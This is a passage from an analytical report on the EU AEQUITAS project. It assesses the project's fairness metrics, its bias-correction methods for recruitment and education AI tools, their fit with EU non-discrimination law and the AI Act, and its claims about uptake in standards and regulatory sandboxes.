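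The formula does not determine which context to use. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes the same point about conditional demographic parity, which requires the gap to be zero within each context, and cautions that contextual variables can bring earlier unfairness into the comparison. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) compares the choice of context to objective justification in indirect discrimination cases.

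The comparison shows how CDD can hide discrimination. In court, the claimant first shows a disadvantage, and the defendant then has to justify the rule that caused it. A provider that controls for the factor it would use as a justification may never find the disadvantage. For example, if the distance modifier in Adecco's matching tool hurt an ethnic minority, an analyst who compared only candidates living at the same distance from the employer would see no gap from that rule. The analyst would have assumed that distance matters for the job, which Adecco would have to prove.

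Calegari's method calls for contextual variables that the law or experts in the field recognise as relevant, but the experiments did not apply that test. For the Portuguese data, Calegari used every remaining feature as a context. For the Canary data, experts chose ten features that they expected to affect marks most. But a strong effect on marks does not make a feature a legitimate context. Poverty, for example, affects marks, but few people would accept it as a reason to give a child fewer opportunities.

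Parents' education is a particularly questionable context to use when measuring socio-economic disadvantage, because it is part of that disadvantage. In the worked example, 2,680 of the 2,688 better-off pupils have mothers at the highest education level, so the context largely duplicates the protected attribute. Calegari argues that including such variables helps to reveal structural inequality, in line with the law's aim of substantive equality. But holding parents' education constant removes its effect from the comparison. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics With EU Non-discrimination Law*, Yousefi, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2023) argue that substantive equality requires recognising that some groups start at a disadvantage. On that view, a gap that disappears when parents' education is held constant still needs attention.

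The choice of context is easier to defend in recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses conditional demographic parity to study gender bias there, on the grounds that selection should depend on qualifications, not gender. Someone still has to check that the job requires those qualifications. A team can reduce the risk of abuse by choosing the context and recording its reasons before seeing any results, then reporting DD alongside CDD.

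### What a tolerance of 20 points lets through

The worked example would count as fair, because its CDD of 15.6 points is below the tolerance. But at the highest education level, the only one where a real comparison is possible, the gap is 27.6 points, which exceeds the tolerance. The example passes only because the average includes thousands of pupils with almost no better-off pupils to compare them with.

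The tolerance is also generous when the groups are of equal size. In the driving-job example, the original DD of 23.8 points exceeds the 20-point tolerance. If the software shortlisted 24 of the 100 women instead of 20, and still shortlisted 40 of the men, women's DD would fall to 18.4 points. The result would then count as fair, even though women would succeed at only 60% of the men's rate. Under the American four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employment, a rate below 80% of the men's would be a warning sign. EU law has no such rule, but its absence doesn't make the tolerance easier to justify.

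The tolerance can miss even the total exclusion of a small minority. Suppose that 1,000 pupils apply for a programme, 50 of them from an ethnic minority, and the system rejects all 50 but accepts half of the other 950. The minority then makes up 50 of the 525 rejections (9.5%) and none of the acceptances, so its DD is 9.5 points and the system counts as fair. Comparing the two groups' acceptance rates, 0% and 50%, would reveal the exclusion. Wachter and colleagues objected to the courts' older test because it gave smaller minorities less protection. A fixed tolerance on DD or CDD brings back this problem, in this case for ethnic origin, the only ground on which EU equality law fully covers schools.

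### Whether the measure fits EU law

Neither experiment tests a combination of protected ground and field that the equality directives cover. The results may be relevant under the Charter, national law or Article 10, but they cannot validate a measure of unlawful discrimination under the directives. An experiment on ethnic origin in schools, or on sex in recruitment, would have been a better test of such a measure.

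*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) states that EU law does not protect socio-economic status, although ten of the 27 member states had related grounds in their national law in 2019. Calegari wrongly cites the paper as emphasising socio-economic status as a legally protected dimension.

Roy and colleagues also doubt that conditional demographic parity is enough in socio-economic settings. They used American census data to train a model that predicts who has a high income, while keeping the rates for men and women similar within each occupation. The model predicted a high income for 28% of men and 24% of women. Among people in the top 5% for capital gains, the rates were about 90% for men and 86% for women, compared with 24% and 22% among everyone else. A gap between these two groups is unsurprising in a model that predicts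 income, so it is weak evidence of unfairness. But it does show that keeping rates similar for men and women within occupations can leave large differences by wealth in place.

The alternative, Socio-Economic Parity, requires less wealthy members of each protected group to receive favourable outcomes at the same rate as the whole population. It also gives extra weight to people who make more effort, using working hours as a proxy. Calegari's measure leaves the choice of context open, whereas this one builds in a particular view of what people deserve. This makes the policy choice easier to see, but does not make it a requirement of EU law.

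Meding also objects that Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act concerns a system's data, so metrics designed for a model's outputs do not directly apply to it. CDD can partly meet this objection because a team can also calculate it from recorded outcomes, such as the pupils' actual maths scores. Calegari calculated it only from predictions, and those results fit better in risk management under Article 9 and in the provider's technical documentation, which must cover potentially discriminatory impacts.

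Calegari would reply to most of these objections that CDD only supplies evidence. The paper says that the exact tolerance is unimportant for its purposes and leaves the final judgement to legal experts. Wachter and colleagues also say that CDD cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal or justified. This limited role fits less well with Calegari's claim that CDD is essential for a fairness assessment that meets legal requirements, or with the website's description of the resulting plots and fair shares as "compliance-ready".

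The fair share is also the wrong kind of evidence for this purpose, because it doesn't show the size of a disparity and it depends on a limit that the developer chose. Wachter and colleagues wanted courts to see the size, and they warned against letting developers set the limits of acceptable disparity by default. A court or regulator would learn more from a table like the one for threshold 0.45, with the number of people in each group, the gap at each level, and the reason for choosing the context.

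## Correcting data and models, and presenting the evidence to regulators

A team that finds a disparity it cannot justify has to change the data, the way the model learns, or a rule elsewhere in the system. AEQUITAS concluded from its case studies that most of the unfairness came from biased, incomplete or unrepresentative data, which algorithms could only partly correct. A team therefore needs to examine its data before it tries to repair a model.

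### Examining the recruitment data

The AEQUITAS project designed its Fair Data Collection, Governance and Management method and tried it on data from Adecco and from Akkodis, an engineering company in the same group. In workshops that ALLAI coordinated, participants assessed Adecco's dataset and matching tool against the principles of the AI Act. According to AEQUITAS, they found much the same problems as at Akkodis. The data represented some groups poorly, and features such as location could stand in for protected attributes. Checking one attribute at a time could also miss disadvantages specific to a combination of attributes, such as those faced by women in a particular region.

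The main case reports give these findings but not the steps behind them, so a team would do better to work from Article 10(2). That provision covers where the data came from and why they were originally collected, how the team cleaned and labelled them, what the team assumes they measure, and which gaps remain.

The Akkodis data show how hard it can be to fill such gaps. AEQUITAS describes the dataset as having 21,377 entries and 40 columns, covering recruitment from 2019 to 2023. The columns include gender, age, region of residence, skills and interview evaluations. Each entry records one step in a candidate's progress, so there are fewer candidates than entries. Recording each step helps a team find the stage at which a gap appears, but counting entries as people would give extra weight to candidates who got further.

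AEQUITAS lists country of origin among the characteristics most exposed to recruiters' bias. But the people who anonymised the data removed citizenship because it carried a high risk of re-identification. Nobody using this dataset can now test whether foreign candidates fail interviews more often than Italians with the same skills. Removing the column also could not correct any discrimination in the interviews, because the interviewers had met the candidates.

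The risk was real, because the only Norwegian engineer in a small Italian region may be recognisable without a name. But Akkodis could have calculated success rates by citizenship first and released only the totals, or grouped citizenships into a few broad categories. The dataset's public record, *Aequitas WP7 Use Case HR2 Akkodis STEM data 1.0* (2024), also restricts the files to approved users, which already limits who could try to identify anyone. The race equality directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality as such, but citizenship often goes with ethnic origin, so a gap in success rates between citizenships would have been a useful warning of indirect discrimination.

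### How the corrections work

Adecco's data are openly licensed. Borghesi (2023), in *AEQUITAS. WP7. USE CASE HR1. DESC. v1.0*, describes two ways to deal with historical inequality in the data, either balancing them or leaving them as they are and correcting the algorithm. AEQUITAS tried three corrections, one before training and two during it.

The correlation remover changes the data before training. For each feature, it estimates how much the feature varies with the protected attribute and subtracts that part:

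x′ = x − b(s − s̄)

Here x is the feature, s is the protected attribute coded as a number, s̄ is its average, and b is the slope of the straight line relating x to s. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, with the men averaging ten years of experience and the women eight. For a man and a woman who each have nine years, the method would change his value to eight and hers to ten. The method removes only straight-line relationships, so a complex model may still be able to infer sex from a combination of features.

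The prejudice remover adds a penalty during training when predictions depend on the protected attribute, and leaves the data unchanged. Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model to predict the outcome well while making the protected attribute as hard as possible to infer from its output.

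In its basic form, adversarial debiasing pushes the system towards equal success rates for every group, which FairBridge calls independence. In the driving-job example, it would push the software to shortlist men and women at equal rates even though fewer of the women hold the lorry licence the job requires. A team therefore has to decide whether a disparity is justified before choosing a correction, or it may train the model to ignore a legitimate requirement.

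### Results at Adecco

According to AEQUITAS, adversarial debiasing gave the best balance between fairness and performance at Adecco. The case report has no figures for this. It says only that accuracy and precision "remained stable" and that the fairness measures "improved significantly", so a regulator could not tell from it how large the improvement was.

Three of the four measures also overlap. Statistical parity difference, disparate impact and demographic parity ratio all compare groups' success rates, by subtraction or division. Only equalised odds ratio takes account of the true outcome. AEQUITAS did not use CDD here, although this case would have suited it better than the education case did.

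The experiment used models trained on a snapshot of the matches that Adecco's tool had proposed. If the models were also trained to predict those matches, "accuracy" would mean agreement with the tool suspected of bias, and stable accuracy would not show that the corrected model finds better candidates. AEQUITAS presents the result as a pathway for Adecco and does not report that the company changed its live tool.

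The experiments also supported the earlier finding about the distance modifier. Features related to distance carried bias into the models' outputs, though AEQUITAS does not report the size of the effect. Adecco could remove the modifier, which would be more direct than training a model to compensate for it.

For the separate language-model component that screens CVs, the team tried neutralising gendered words and evening out the distribution of keywords. Both reduced the disparities in ranking, though the case report again gives no figures. Gaps remained, especially in small groups. According to the project's overview, the Akkodis case also included a test of FaUCI, an algorithm the project developed for fairness across combinations of attributes, but the case report gives no results for it.

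### Residualization in education

For the Canary Islands tool, the project worked with economists on a method called socio-economic residualization. The method first estimates the score expected from a pupil's circumstances, such as parents' education, socio-economic status and immigration background. It then trains the model on the residual, the difference between the actual and expected scores. Under the economists' theory of equal opportunity, the residual counts as the result of individual effort.

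AEQUITAS compared residualization with the correlation remover and with learned fair representations, a method that re-encodes the data to hide protected information. It rated residualization best on every fairness measure, including CDD, "without unacceptable accuracy loss". The case report again gives no figures for the comparison.

The method itself may explain part of this success. Subtracting the effect of socio-economic status from the scores leaves a residual that is only weakly related to that status, so a model trained to predict the residual should show small gaps between socio-economic groups. The accuracy comparison is also hard to interpret, because predicting a residual is a different task from predicting a score.

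More importantly, the method changes which pupils appear to need help. Take two invented pupils on the agency's scale, where the average is 500 and scores below 400 are "low":

| Pupil | Actual score | Score expected from circumstances | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor family | 390 | 380 | +10 |
| From a well-off family | 520 | 580 | −60 |

A school that used residuals to choose pupils for enrichment would recognise the first pupil for doing well in difficult circumstances. If it used them to allocate remedial teaching, it would prioritise the second pupil, even though the first is the one in the lowest band. Residuals also reflect illness, luck, the quality of teaching and any circumstance the questionnaires missed, so they do not measure "effort" alone.

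Residualization also fits poorly with the project's use of CDD. Calegari used parents' education as a context that might explain a gap, whereas residualization treats it as an unfair advantage to remove. Both positions have defenders, but a provider that took both in one assessment would have to explain why.

### When a group is too small

AEQUITAS then generated synthetic datasets with extreme imbalances to see when the corrections would stop working. At Adecco, adversarial debiasing still did better than the alternatives, but its performance fell once minority groups became very small. The Adecco report gives no specific size. In education, fairness under residualization stopped improving and the results became noisier when a group fell below about 5% of the data. The project's overview repeats the 5% figure as a general threshold.

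A group's percentage share alone is a poor guide, because statistical noise depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In a dataset of 32,000 pupils, 5% is 1,600, and a success rate of about one half would have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Among the 649 Portuguese pupils, 5% is about 32, and the margin would be 17 points. The share still matters during training, because a model can have a low average error and still do badly on a small minority. A team should therefore report both the number and the share.

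AEQUITAS concludes that correction cannot replace representative data, but representative data may not be enough either. If an ethnic minority makes up 3% of a region's pupils, it will make up 3% of a representative dataset and fall below the threshold. The provider would have to collect extra data on those pupils or tell schools that it could not establish how well the tool works for them. Synthetic records are a weaker remedy, because the generator has to learn the minority's characteristics from the same few real cases.

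### Is it lawful to use protected attributes for correction?

To make these corrections, the team must know who belongs to which group, at least during training. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) uses hypothetical recruitment cases to examine whether data protection law allows this. An employer cannot rely on applicants' consent, because the imbalance of power means they do not give it freely. For data on sex and age, the employer's legal obligation not to discriminate may be a sufficient basis. Ruohonen thinks a team may also use data on ethnic origin if there is a substantial public interest and the team meets all the AI Act's conditions for sensitive data, now in Article 4a.

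In Ruohonen's view, even with good intentions, a team could not lawfully infer ethnicity from photographs on CVs it had collected from the web, or send sensitive data to specialist researchers abroad. Someone might later show that synthetic data would have been enough, which would undermine the team's case for using real data. Ruohonen also sees a problem with the duty to delete the data after correcting the bias, since many providers keep retraining their models. A provider that retrains every month would need to check for bias each time, possibly without the data it used before.

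Even when a team is allowed to hold the data, equality law may still restrict how it uses them. AEQUITAS warns that corrections to a model's finished scores may need protected attributes at the time of use, "which may not be legally permissible". The correlation remover can have the same problem, because new applicants' data normally need the same adjustment as the training data. In the earlier example, the employer would count a man's nine years of experience as eight because he is a man. He could claim direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. EU law does permit positive action, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences that leave no room to assess candidates individually.

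Adversarial debiasing is easier to defend if sex is not an input to the finished model, because the model then gives a man and a woman with identical applications the same score. The law is still unsettled in that case, because developers have used sex to shape the scoring rule. Dropping an unjustified rule, such as Adecco's distance modifier, avoids this legal uncertainty because it treats nobody differently by sex or origin.

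### What the tools produce for an authority

AEQUITAS lists dashboards, plots and "model cards", which are standard summaries of a model, as outputs of the project's software. The University of Bologna and its partners say the Experimenter, the project's test software, also produces audit trails. The table matches these outputs to the duties they could support.

| Output | AI Act duty it could support | What the team would need to add |
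|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | Risk management (Article 9) | Legal reasons for the choices |
| Dashboards of disparities before and after correction | Examining and mitigating bias (Article 10) | Number of people in each group, and the gap at the threshold in use |
| CDD plots and fair shares | Testing against measures set beforehand (Article 9) | Reasons for the context and the tolerance |
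| Model cards with data sources, attributes, correction settings and trade-offs | Technical documentation (Article 11) and information for deployers (Article 13) | Intended purpose, known limits and oversight measures |
| Audit trails of development choices | Quality management (Article 17) | Logs of the system in operation, which Article 12 requires separately |

The appliedAI Institute's *Bias mitigation* also links bias correction to Article 15(4), on resilience against errors and inconsistencies.

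For recruitment and education systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. An authority may see the provider's documents only when it investigates, perhaps years later. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years but delete any special-category data much sooner, so it needs to save the counts for each group before it deletes the data.

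Equality bodies, the national institutions that help victims of discrimination, may also ask for the documents. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), from their European network, Equinet, lists problems they face, including ambiguous thresholds, the use of statistical evidence in court, missing data and the poor fit between fairness measures and the law. A clear record of a team's choices would help an equality body challenge those choices, but AEQUITAS's software cannot provide a legal threshold where the law doesn't set one.

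### The European standards on bias and data

Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, could settle some of these choices. Once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced the publication of its reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

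The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates the current version to November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and from choices in algorithm design. Its scope includes bias that providers and deployers do not want, judged by what they specified for the system. This way of defining bias resembles the Information Flow Model's disputed definition, and a standard limited to it could miss Adecco's distance modifier, which worked as specified. But the scope also allows for other kinds of bias, which the standard will need to include if it is to cover all of Article 10.

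A companion standard covers the quality and governance of datasets. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that the drafting committee sent provisional drafts of both to the Commission in February 2025. Neither was a harmonised standard by mid-October 2026, since EN 18286 was the first.

To save time, the standards organisations decided that a delayed AI standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. The drafting committee would then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). An equality group that objected to the definition of bias might therefore see no change in the first edition. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations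 work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

No record was found of AEQUITAS contributing to either standard. The public deliverables and publications in CORDIS's *Assessment and Engineering of Equitable, Unbiased, Impartial and Trustworthy AI Systems* include no such contribution, and the project's final summary reports none. Individual partners may still have taken part through national committees.

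### Regulatory sandboxes and the claims of uptake

AEQUITAS calls its environment a "pre-regulatory sandbox", but a company that tests a system there gets neither the supervision nor the legal benefits of a regulatory sandbox. Providers in a regulatory sandbox develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, as the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* explains. They receive an exit report that can support their conformity assessment, and the authority will not fine them for breaching the Act if they follow the agreed plan and guidance in good faith.

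The project's accounts of its uptake differ in strength:

- The website says that the framework's modular design "allows alignment" with EUSAiR, an EU project supporting sandboxes, and with IT4LIA, Italy's AI Factory. AI Factories are EU-backed centres that offer companies and researchers computing power and support.
- In October 2025 the University of Bologna and its partners said that sandboxes and the AI Factory "will" adopt the framework, and that all partner companies had committed to using it internally.
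- The final summary on CORDIS says that EU guidance on sandboxes has already taken up the project's methods as "building blocks", and that the AI Factory is integrating them.

The final summary does not name the guidance, which makes its strongest claim hard to check. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025), which proposes a framework for technical tests in sandboxes, noted in September 2025 that there were still no official technical guidelines. The Commission has also drafted a regulation to set common rules for establishing, running and supervising sandboxes, according to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026). It had not yet adopted such rules in April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Fairness methods would in any case fit better in supporting guidelines than in a regulation about procedure.

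EUSAiR is the most likely source of such guidelines. Its *Action Plan* includes plans for guidelines, frameworks and tools for national authorities, and pilot tests with AI providers. No published EUSAiR guidance crediting AEQUITAS has been found, though AEQUITAS's methods could appear there uncredited. EUSAiR was scheduled to end on 1 December 2026, according to the AI-on-Demand platform's *EUSAiR*, so any further uptake would depend on the national authorities.

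The AI Factory claim is plausible, since IT4LIA is based in Bologna, but it too comes only from the project itself. A connection to an AI Factory could also give AEQUITAS a practical route into sandboxes, because the European Commission lists AI Factories among the organisations that could join EUSAiR's pilots, especially if they supported a participating provider.

The project also partnered with BIAS, a four-year EU project on AI in the labour market. The partners wanted to understand how AI affects workers and to "inform policies accordingly", according to CORDIS's *Combating AI bias in the labour market*. The announcement lists workshops each project would hold separately in 2024, but no joint policy paper.
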